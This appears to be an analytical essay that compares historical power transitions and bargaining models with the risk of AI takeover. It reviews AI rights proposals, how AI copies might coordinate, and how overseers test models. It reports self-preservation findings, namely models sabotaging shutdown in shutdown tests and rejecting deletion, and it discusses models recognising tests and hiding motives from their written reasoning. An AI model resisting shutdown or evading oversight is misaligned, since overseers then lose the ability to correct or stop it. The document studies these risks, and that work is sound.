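Britain crushed rebellions in Canada in 1837 and 1838, then conceded much of what the moderate reformers had wanted. From 1848 its governors in Canada chose ministers who had the support of the elected assembly. Britain kept control of foreign policy, so when it declared war in 1914, Canada and the other dominions were at war too. But they signed the peace treaty separately, and in 1922 Canada declined to promise troops for a possible war with Turkey until its own parliament had considered the matter. Britain did not punish Canada for this. An imperial conference declared the dominions equal in status to Britain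 in 1926, and the Statute of Westminster (1931) ended the British parliament's power to legislate for a dominion without its consent.

The dominions had little to gain from fighting Britain. The Royal Navy protected them, and they could borrow cheaply in London. Australia didn't adopt the main parts of the Statute of Westminster until 1942, and New Zealand waited until 1947. Britain had little to gain from a fight either, because it could trade with Canada without ruling it. In 1939 Canada decided for itself to go to war, and declared it a week after Britain did. South Africa's parliament voted 80 to 67 to join, and Ireland, which had also become a dominion, stayed neutral.

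Ireland won dominion status in 1922 only after a guerrilla war. Britain had also fought its American colonists in 1775, although they had as much in common with Britain as the Canadians did later. It refused India dominion status until 1947. The peaceful cases mostly involved British or other European settlers, and the British government found it easier to trust people it regarded as its own.

### How declining powers usually behave

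Two cases from one empire are too few to show how often a declining state gives way. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of the world's largest economies and stayed down for at least five years. They wanted to know how often such states retrench, meaning they cut their commitments to fit their reduced means.

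The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a policy brief that MacDonald and Parent wrote about the study, reports that between 11 and 15 of the 18 declining powers retrenched, or 61 to 83 per cent. War broke out close to the change in rank in one to four cases. These figures are ranges because some cases are doubtful. Declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and those in steep decline signed about twice as many new alliance agreements.

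This is a much lower rate of war than the five in ten that Organski and Kugler found, but MacDonald and Parent count any loss of rank among the great powers, not only contests for first place, and they look for wars around the time of the loss. Their figure is a better guide to ordinary decline, while Organski and Kugler's is better for contests for first place.

The evidence that retrenchment works is weaker. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched recovered their former rank, while none of the three that did not retrench recovered theirs. With so few cases, this could be chance. If the six recoveries had been distributed at random among the eighteen cases, all six would have fallen among the retrenchers 27 per cent of the time. States may also find it easier to retrench when their rivals are mild, in which case the mildness of their rivals would explain part of their success.

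MacDonald and Parent found that faster decline led to more retrenchment and fewer disputes, which is surprising because bargaining theory associates fast power shifts with preventive war. The finding and the theory may be compatible, because even a fast decline takes a great power years, and its government can revise its policy many times in that period. Retrenchment was also often mild. The average declining state still increased its military spending by 2.2 per cent over five years, compared with 8.4 per cent for the others.

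Their later book, *Twilight of the Titans*, uses sixteen cases and reaches a similar conclusion. Defense One (2018) reports that most of the states in it cut back promptly and in proportion, because they wanted to stay solvent. In *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (2024), MacDonald and Parent list circumstances that make cutting back easier: partners who can take over some of the burden, commitments that a state can drop one at a time, and local conditions that favour defence over conquest.

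A declining state that cuts back too far might invite an attack. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) quotes Joshua Shifrinson's argument that a rising state preys less intensely on a declining one the more that state can hurt it. Britain fits this argument well, because it gave up its position in the Americas but kept the world's largest navy.

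### Conditions that also appear before wars

Several conditions recur in the peaceful cases. All of them also appear, at least partly, in cases that ended in violence.

| Condition | In the peaceful cases | In violent cases |
|---|---|---|
| The riser is fairly content | Americans and dominions prospered under British-led trade | Germany prospered under it too before 1914 |
| Change is gradual | It took decades | Germany gained on Britain for four decades |
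| The declining side has other enemies | Britain feared Germany, France and Russia | In 1914 Germany feared France as well as Russia |
| The two share institutions or culture | Language, law and elected parliaments | The American colonies in 1775 |
| Conquest would bring little | Britain could trade without ruling | The First World War ruined several of the states that began it |
| The riser's demands are limited | Neither the Americans nor the dominions wanted to rule Britain | The rebels' offer in Saint-Domingue in 1791 |

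No single condition kept the peace, but some of the violent cases show why a particular condition failed. Britain was more willing to make concessions to the United States because it had other enemies, none of them allied with the United States. Germany also had another enemy, France, but France was Russia's ally, so a concession to Russia would have strengthened both. Low gains from conquest restrain leaders only if they recognise that the gains are low. Limited demands help only if the other side is willing to meet them, and the planters of Saint-Domingue were not.

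Limited demands matter most for the flip argument. The United States wanted Britain out of its neighbourhood, and winning a war against Britain would have added little to what it could get by asking, so S was only slightly higher than C in the inequality. The classic argument assumes an AI that wants everything humans have. An AI with demands as limited as those of the United States in 1896 would already lack the goals that make a takeover attractive.

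### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes ways to create some of these conditions between humans and AIs. He recommends better tests of the abilities that would matter in a conflict, war games that include AI systems, and research into how AIs reach their decisions. He also suggests designing AIs to analyse evidence as humans do, so that both sides estimate the odds of a war in similar ways.

Better measurement could narrow any disagreement about the odds, but AIs would still have a reason to hide dangerous abilities from the people testing them. Accurate figures also would not solve a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know the odds.

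Goldstein proposes dealing with power shifts by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving AI systems. Of his proposals, this one deals most directly with the commitment problem. The limit could allow some growth, as long as it kept the AIs' chance of winning from rising too far between one opportunity to revise the terms and the next.

States have tried a similar cap. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of large warships, allowing Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Each signatory could watch the others fairly easily, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Even so, Japan came to resent its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits by 1937. A better training method is much harder to see than a battleship, and rival developers, as well as the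 AIs, would have to accept the cap. A cap can give the two sides more time to reach a settlement, but it lasts only while those it restrains would rather keep it than abandon it.

To limit any war that did start, Goldstein would set clear lines for both sides to respect. Developers could separate civilian AIs from military ones. Governments could give AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that fighting might stay at its borders. He also borrows from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that nuclear powers publish price lists for destroyed cities. A similar list for AIs might match each human city to a computing cluster.

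A territory would give AIs something to lose, but it would also give them secure computers, a power supply and a place to build weapons without inspection by human police. Like the Golan Heights, it would strengthen its holder in the next round of bargaining. The list of penalties has a different weakness. An AI that keeps copies of itself in several places might lose so little if humans destroyed one cluster that the threat wouldn't deter it from attacking a city.

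Goldstein's most ambitious proposal is to bring AIs into democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. Scholars disagree about why, and the Venezuela crisis is one disputed case. Christopher Layne argued in *Kant or Cant* (1994) that Britain backed down because of its strategic position, not because it was dealing with another democracy.

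Voting also raises a practical problem because AI citizens can copy themselves. In a country with 50 million human voters, 51 million AI copies could outvote all the humans if each copy had a vote. If all copies of a model share one vote, AIs may do most of the country's work and have almost no say in its laws. Elections keep the peace between groups only while the losers expect to live tolerably under the winners. Southern states left the American union in 1860 and 1861 because they didn't expect this after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency.

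Some of Goldstein's suggestions also work against one another. He wants AIs to have varied designs and loyalties to different countries, because a group that can't coordinate is less able to rebel. But the separate AI state he suggests would give them a government to coordinate through.

### Contract and property rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) contains the most developed proposal of this kind. They think the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. They avoid relying on claims about AI consciousness. They aim to give a misaligned AI more to gain from peace than from war when it has some chance against humans but isn't sure to win.

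Companies currently own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting AIs down and retraining them. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff, and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
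| AIs leave humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack. Each then gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had in peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and say they chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because an AI that expects to be deleted anyway has nothing left to lose.

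A right not to be deleted would help only in some cases. Suppose it guarantees AIs 1,500 if they obey while humans exploit their labour, which leaves humans with 3,500. AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. But this works only if the two sides have more than 4,000 to share, since AIs need over 1,000 and humans over 3,000. If a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right can keep the peace. Even where the right works, peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AIs, because if humans left them alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

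Contracts can benefit both sides. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side's total gain passes the 5,000 that either could get from a one-sided attack. They conclude that cooperation then becomes the best strategy for both. Courts can enforce many small contracts, but Salib and Goldstein say a treaty not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

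The result depends on the model's assumption that a side that attacks gets a total of 5,000, however much it earned earlier. This rules out the pattern that the flip argument predicts, in which a side trades for years, keeps its earnings and then attacks. If a side could keep its earnings, it would compare an attack only with the trade still to come, and it would keep trading only if, at every point, it expected at least another 1,667 exchanges.

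Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally only mean more exchanges are needed. But if an AI discounts heavily enough, no number of exchanges is sufficient. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year away at more than about 80 per cent of the same gain today. A 0.06 per cent chance each day that its developers will replace it has the same effect as this much discounting. Larger gains from each exchange would make the condition easier to meet.

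War remains possible even when trade is very profitable. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If trade gives each side a total of 6,000, trading is better only when the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to trade. If it gives each side 10,000, a 17 per cent chance is enough. Contract rights can therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the trust that peace requires.

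Salib and Goldstein cite research that links trade to peace. A review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies supporting the link as finding the opposite. Saumitra Jha found less religious violence in Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries. But Jha attributes this partly to the Muslims' links to overseas trade, which their Hindu neighbours could not seize or easily copy. An AI might be able to both seize and copy what humans offer. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Kupchan argues that trade usually deepens a peace that diplomats have already begun.

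The scheme also requires that humans still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which can make it worth hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because the half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers. Salib and Goldstein accept that such trade isn't guaranteed, since an AI can copy itself and is less short of time than a lawyer. Comparative advantage also doesn't ensure a living wage. If a person's work is worth $20 a day to an AI but the land and energy they use are worth $50, the AI gains more by taking the land and energy, unless the cost or risk of doing so is high enough.

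### When concessions strengthen the riser

An AI that can earn money can buy computers, hire people and pay for research that makes it stronger. Salib and Goldstein expect the rights to do more good than harm, because an AI with property has something to lose and courts can fine it. In the inequality, rights raise C, and the AI's growing wealth may raise p.

On the scale used earlier, an AI resists if its chance of success, p, exceeds a threshold of C plus 0.05. Suppose an AI without rights has a C of 0.2 and a p of 0.2. It obeys, because its threshold is 0.25. Rights raise C to 0.6 and the threshold to 0.65. If the AI's new wealth raises p to 0.5, it still obeys, and by a wider margin than before. If p rises to 0.7, it resists, and the rights have caused the rebellion they were meant to prevent. Peace depends on whether C or p rises faster, and nobody has measured either.

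The timing of the offer matters too. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that humans might give AIs the autonomy they ask for and eventually many of adults' legal rights, but admits that doing this in response to signs of misalignment appears risky. An AI that learned it could win rights by seeming dangerous would have a reason to seem dangerous. Britain faced the same problem each time it rewarded an American threat, but it could see that American aims were limited.

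Rights might also make it harder to switch an AI off. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that giving AIs rights would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down", and replies that human rights law has always balanced one person's rights against another's. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues in more detail that existing law would allow an off-switch for an AI with rights as long as officials followed fair procedures. It adds that an advanced AI may cooperate less if humans treat it as an object they can delete at will.

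This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A hearing before a shutdown would warn the AI that it was about to lose everything, when it has the least to gain from complying. Officials could suspend the AI first and hold the hearing afterwards, as they already do with some dangerous goods, but only while they are still able to suspend it.

### Who can revoke the deal

Lord Sankey, a senior British judge, observed in 1935 that Britain's parliament could still repeal the Statute of Westminster as a matter of abstract law, but that this was "theory and has no relation to realities". Canada's independence under the statute was secure because Britain could no longer have taken it back without unacceptable consequences. Similarly, as AIs with legal rights grew stronger, they would have more reason to trust that humans would not revoke those rights, but humans would have less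 assurance that the AIs would keep their side of the bargain.

The United States shows how a risen power may treat old promises. The canal treaty of 1901 promised ships of all nations equal tolls, but in 1912 Congress exempted American ships sailing between American ports. Britain protested that this broke the treaty. President Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption in 1914, although Britain could not have forced him to. But in 1956 the United States used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal in Egypt.

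Britain could tolerate both outcomes because the United States didn't want anything that Britain needed to survive. The AIs that Salib and Goldstein describe might want the land, energy and computers that people depend on, so a broken promise could harm people far more than it harmed Britain.

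## Where AI differs from states and soldiers

Developers influence what an AI wants, because its goals come from the training they give it, whereas Britain had no say in what the Americans of 1896 wanted. Developers also build, copy and test the AI, which gives them more control over it than any government ever had over a rival or an army. Some of these differences make defection less likely than the historical record suggests, and others make it more likely.

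### Where the goals come from

States and soldiers bring their own interests to a relationship. A ruler can safely assume that soldiers want more pay and don't want to die, but nobody can assume that an AI is dissatisfied. If training worked as intended, it would give the AI a high value of complying (C), strong scruples against the acts a takeover requires (k) and little interest in ruling (S), so the AI would keep obeying however strong it became.

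Rulers have tried to shape soldiers too. The Ottomans took Janissaries as boys and trained them for years, yet the men still rebelled to protect their pay and position. Developers have much more control over an AI, since they can alter any part of it and discard versions they don't like.

But training may fail to instil the intended goals. Goldstein explains that developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour. The reward may not match what they want, as when an AI earns approval for answers that merely sound right. Or the AI may learn a goal that fits their intentions in training but not elsewhere. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of a video game during training, for example, a program may learn to run to the right and ignore the coin.

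*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI alignment to contracts between people, which are usually incomplete. A contract to supply peas, for example, may not cover rotten ones. The farmer and the buyer can settle that by custom or in court, but an AI may fill a gap in its training in a way no person would.

Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, thinks it is an open empirical question whether developers can shape an AI's motives well enough. He thinks fairly rough shaping might be enough for an AI with few routes to power, because its scruples would have to cover only those routes.

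Training can also create preferences that nobody intended. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five openly available models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model was taught that it was its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and that it would end when no copy of them existed. Other versions were taught to identify with their running process, their family of models, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or value judgements, but the versions that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete them 45 percentage points more often than the original models.

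The models only chose between options in imaginary situations, so they might not resist a real deletion. But the experiment suggests that developers could accidentally lower C at the moment of shutdown just by telling an AI what it is.

### Who makes the rising side stronger

A rising state grows by its own efforts. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rising side decides whether to arm and the declining side decides whether to attack. With AI, the side that expects to decline is paying for the other's growth. It is more like the ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model, who chooses how strong to make her army. If she knows how strong her enemies are, she never builds an army that would turn on her. A single developer that controlled all AI and understood its own systems could likewise keep p, the chance that resistance succeeds, below the level at which the systems would resist.

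Real developers compete. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose ground to companies that hand more decisions to AI. Governments face similar pressure from their rivals. Suppose two developers can each build a model that earns its maker 3 but creates a risk equal to a loss of 2 for each developer. Each developer gains 1 by building, whatever the other does. But if both build, each loses 1, while if neither builds, each gets zero.

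Stopping the use of AI may also become harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in human skills once they think AI will replace those skills. A country that had let its supply of engineers or doctors shrink could not easily go back to managing without AI.

Humans could also lose control of the growth if AIs do most of the work of building their successors. Hao and Ho asked their models to configure a more capable successor. The original models chose one that would follow the human operator in 96 per cent of cases. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of cases. These choices were again hypothetical, but a developer that delegated such decisions could no longer assume that it controlled the next system's capabilities or goals.

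### Whether copies would act together

A state has a government and an army has a chain of command, so it is usually clear who decides to fight. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with a story about an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network. Lawyers could count them as one agent because they run the same model, or as seventeen because they run separately. The flip argument depends on whether all seventeen would join a revolt.

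Goldstein borrows an example from Thomas Schelling in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. Together they could overpower him, but nobody wants to be among the first six shot. Copies of an AI might not have this problem if they considered any single copy expendable.

Hao and Ho tested something close to this. They told each model that a maintainer wanted to shut it down, delete its parameters and give its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated model. They also asked each model whether it considered an identical copy to be itself.

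| What the model had learned to identify with | Said an identical copy was itself | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (original models) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its family of models | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Its running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

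An AI's counterpart to the fear of death therefore seems to depend partly on training. A model that identifies with its weights may readily give up one copy, while one that identifies with its running process objects even if a perfect duplicate replaces it.

Copying can make resistance more or less attractive to an AI. Unlike a general who fails in a coup, an AI that fails might leave copies that carry on with its goals. Suppose the AI gets 0.6 from complying and 1 from successful resistance, with 0.05 subtracted for trying. If failure is worth nothing to it, it resists when its chance of success is above 65 per cent. If surviving copies raise the value of failure to 0.4, the threshold falls to 42 per cent.

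But an AI with copies elsewhere also has less reason to fight its own shutdown. Suppose operators are about to switch off one copy, and the survival of the others is worth 0.4 to it. If the operators would delete all the copies after a revolt, it resists only if its chance of success is above 45 per cent. If they would leave the others running, it resists above about 8 per cent. The threat of deleting every copy is therefore a strong deterrent to a first revolt. But once one copy has revolted, the others expect deletion and have little to lose by revolting too. Similarly, many sepoy regiments rose in 1857 when they thought the British were about to disarm them.

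*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) studied how three recent models treated other models in a simulated economy. Each model earned credits by doing tasks and paid ten credits a round for its upkeep. A model whose balance fell below zero would shut down for good. Each model then chose between options that paid different amounts to itself and to another model.

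OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for another model as highly as its own if the prompt described that model as its "continuation", its "fork" or having similar goals. It was often willing to be shut down so that its continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never for a fork, even though both words described a duplicate of everything in its memory up to that point. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every other model, including ones with different weights. GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol.

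Perrault and Wilder warn that such results may not carry over to new settings, and a disposition that changes with one word is a weak basis for predicting a revolt. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that copies will automatically act together or that different models won't.

Similarity could still make a conspiracy easier. Officers in a coup have to guess which side the others will join, whereas a copy of an AI model could predict what the other copies will do by asking what it would do itself. Perrault and Wilder looked for this kind of reasoning by telling the models that their score would be an average over many runs. Fable began to favour its own copies over other models, which makes sense if it expected them to act as it did. Sol and GLM mostly kept more for themselves.

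Carlsmith points out that models with different goals have less reason to join forces, because they would have to share what they won. In the inequality, if a takeover leaves an AI with only half of what it wants, S falls from 1 to 0.5. With failure still worth nothing, an AI that gets 0.2 from complying then needs a 50 per cent chance of success instead of 25 per cent, and one that gets 0.6 from complying never joins. In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that AIs have no strong motive to unite against humans, and that a future war might set some humans and AIs against other humans and AIs. Similarly, officers from a divided army have often fought against each other.

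### What principals can inspect

Developers can make a thousand copies of an AI, offer each one a different apparent chance to seize power and then erase the memory, which no ruler could do with a general. They can also read a model's written reasoning and examine the activity inside it. These methods can lower p, because they may reveal a plan or a dangerous ability in time, and can also reduce the uncertainty about strength and intentions that leads states to fight.

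An AI that never defects in testing may still do so on rare occasions in use. If it behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of defection could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 defections. The calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

Models sometimes recognise a test. In Perrault and Wilder's ordinary setting, GLM mentioned that it might be in an evaluation or simulation in 19 per cent of its responses, and Fable did so in 4 per cent. When the researchers told the models in the prompt that it was an evaluation, the figures rose only to 46 and 29 per cent. Sol hardly ever mentioned it. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

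An AI's written reasoning can also leave out what changed its behaviour. Perrault and Wilder could read GLM's full reasoning, and most of the changes they measured came in responses that gave the relevant motive. But GLM also treated another model differently when the prompt said that it spent spare credits on video games, and when GLM decided how to share out tasks, its reasoning did not clearly give this as the cause. For Sol, they had only summaries of the reasoning, which left out several changes almost entirely. This is partly due to the researchers' limited access, since Sol's developer can see more.

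Developers will also struggle to stage a believable chance to take over the world with almost certain success, which is the situation that matters most for the flip argument. An AI clever enough to recognise such a chance would have good reason to suspect a test. That suspicion may keep it obedient for a while, even when the opportunity is real.

### Who needs whom

Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they can let a government fall. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an important check on rulers, because even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army. A ruler who depends on soldiers can't do too much harm to the people those soldiers come from. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' work, taxes and military service.

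Automated police and armies could remove this check. They would appeal to a government because AI that stayed under control would not take bribes or build its own following. That would solve the ruler's guardianship dilemma, but it could be a disaster for everyone else. An automated army without scruples would have fired on the Egyptian crowds of 2011 if President Mubarak had ordered it to. Blaydes and Chaney described a milder version of the problem, in which sultans with imported slave soldiers had less need to compromise with local notables.

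Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if each AI did the job it was given. A test for disloyal AI would miss this harm because the AIs would be obeying. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as governments with large oil revenues often depend less on their taxpayers. Soldiers can check a ruler's power by refusing orders. Training AIs to refuse some orders would restore part of that check, but principals would have to accept a limited form of defection.

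AIs also depend on people, who still build the chip factories, run the power stations and repair the data centres. An AI that seized control but lost the workers who kept its computers running would gain very little, so S is low for such a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, which gives a rough idea of how much production still relies on people.

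This dependence protects people less than it may seem to. Conquerors have often forced the conquered to work, and an AI could also pay people who didn't know whom they were working for. Mohseni plausibly assumes that more capable AIs need people less, but how soon that happens depends on robots as well as intelligence. As machines learned to do the physical work, AIs would gain more from a takeover and less from trade with people, so S would rise and C would fall.

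### When one side is vastly stronger

Goldstein leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, because people who step on an ant hill don't bargain with the ants. In Powell's bargaining model, even a side that is certain to lose a war can keep a share of what is at stake, up to the fraction that the war would destroy. If the war would destroy only a thousandth, the weaker side can keep at most a thousandth.

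Peace also becomes more fragile as d falls. If a war would destroy a thousandth of everything, a disagreement of just over a tenth of a percentage point about each side's odds of winning is enough to rule out a deal, compared with 25 points if it would destroy a fifth. Extreme strength therefore makes conflict more likely and leaves the weaker side with very little even without one.

In a few unequal conflicts, the loser kept more than this. Britain conquered the Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now northern Nigeria, in 1903. It had too few officials of its own to govern the territory, so it kept the local emirs in office and ruled through them. An AI with an overwhelming advantage and no use for people would have no such reason to leave them anything, so its behaviour would depend almost entirely on the goals and scruples it had acquired in training.

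### The objection from economics

Economists have studied a less dramatic kind of disobedience for decades. They call the subordinate an agent and the superior a principal, and study what happens when the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can then earn an agency rent, which is the amount it gets beyond what the principal would need to pay if nothing were hidden. For example, an employee might do six hours' work for eight hours' pay.

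In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this research to answer Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described AIs gradually gaining influence until humans lost control. Hanson finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent produces 100 and skims off 10, then one that produces 200 might skim off 20, which leaves its principal with 180 instead of 90. The models usually assume perfectly rational agents and typically find only modest rents. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old king would be better off with more capable advisers. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different needs to argue for it.

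Stuart Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, takes up the example of the child king. Richard III, who was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in Siam, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study situations where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, so their results don't apply where an agent can get away with betrayal. A commenter objected that Armstrong had chosen his examples selectively and should have asked whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adults did. Armstrong answered that he had mainly used child rulers because Hanson did. Neither Armstrong nor the commenter gave figures for the comparison.

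Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, confirm that most principal-agent models assume a court enforces every contract. They think this assumption is reasonable if the AIs are about as clever as humans, or if other AIs enforce the contracts. They also say that people would stop using AIs if contracts with them couldn't be enforced, although a commenter doubted that people would notice in time.

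Carlier and Davidson therefore see a different main weakness in Hanson's objection, which is that the models measure what an agent gains from the job but not what it does with the money afterwards. Christiano told them that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AIs would save and later use to gain influence or fight. Similarly, an employee who buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer does him great harm without earning an unusual rent.

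The models also seldom include an agent cleverer than its principal. After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In most models, the principal also knows everything the agent could do, so a disaster that nobody foresaw can't happen. Hanson replied in the comments that critics can complain about unproven assumptions in any field of theory. He also said that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his claim, which was only about who bears the burden of argument.

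*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is more optimistic about the economic approach. It argues that the approach was designed for hidden information and conflicting goals, and so applies even when an AI secretly pursues goals of its own. This is persuasive for AIs that cut corners or hide their actions while their principals can still punish them. For such AIs, Hanson's objection is strong, and minor cheating is more likely than revolt. This reasoning applies much less to an AI that no court can restrain.

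Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to look for strange past situations that resemble the strange future they were imagining. They suggested that guards who killed the kings they protected are a closer analogy than most economic models. No court had authority over the Praetorian Guard when it killed Pertinax, and only a stronger army could punish it.

### The differences side by side

| Difference | Term or assumption it changes | Effect on defection |
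|---|---|---|
| Training shapes the AI's goals | C, S and k | Less likely if training works, unpredictable if it fails |
| The declining side builds the rising side | Who controls the growth of p | Less likely while developers can agree to stop |
| Copies share goals and may survive a failure | p and F, but also C at shutdown | Often more likely, though a copy may accept its own shutdown |
| Different models want different things | S, which they would have to share | Less likely |
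| Developers can test and examine an AI | p, and uncertainty about strength and goals | Less likely, unless the AI recognises the tests |
| An automated force may lack soldiers' scruples | k for harming the public | Fewer refusals of a ruler's orders |
| AIs still need human workers | S and C | Less likely now, with less effect as robots improve |
| One side may be vastly stronger | d, the share a war destroys | More likely |
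| AIs may outgrow the courts | p, F and the assumption of enforceable contracts | More likely |

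## Whether disobedience by today's AI systems follows their strength

If the flip argument is right, an AI whose goals conflict with its operators' goals should rarely disobey while it is weak, and disobey more as its chance of success rises. Frequent disobedience by AIs with almost no chance of success would be evidence against the argument, and so would obedience by a misaligned AI that could clearly win. Nobody has yet seen an AI that could reliably overpower the people who run it, so researchers have tested for smaller acts of defection, especially resisting shutdown.

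### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, published the best-known tests in 2025. Its researchers gave a model maths problems and had it run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told the model that the next request would trigger its shutdown. They counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

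*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises a fuller study of thirteen models by Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the message gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

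The position of the order to comply also mattered. Developers usually train models to give more weight to the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a deployment, than to a user's message. Yet *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal review of these experiments, notes that moving the order to the system prompt consistently made models more likely to resist. Grok 4 resisted in 97 per cent of runs with the order in the system prompt, slightly more than with no such order. The effect of position is hard to explain as a calculation about winning, because the model's chance of avoiding shutdown was the same wherever the order appeared.

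### Whether the instructions were unclear

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation, which is that the models were told both to finish the maths and to accept shutdown, but not which took priority. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's, because even saving its work before proceeding with the shutdown counted against the model.

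| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The instructions that gave shutdown priority also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. Palisade's clarified wording was less effective, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test.

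In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply at once, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a trick built into the real puzzle. Such failures were much rarer when it was warned in advance, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of them. The researchers compare its situation to being told in an escape room that taking the key will end the game early.

Palisade found more resistance when it told models "you will never run again", according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. Gemini's calm acceptance of being wiped seems to conflict with that, but Gemini had also been told clearly what took priority. A model might have a mild preference against permanent shutdown and still allow it when its instructions are clear. Google DeepMind accepts that such a preference is possible but thinks the test is too noisy to measure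 it.

The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggested. Palisade's researchers also think the models were mostly trying to finish their task, though Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that they said unclear instructions and a wish to survive "can't be the whole explanation".

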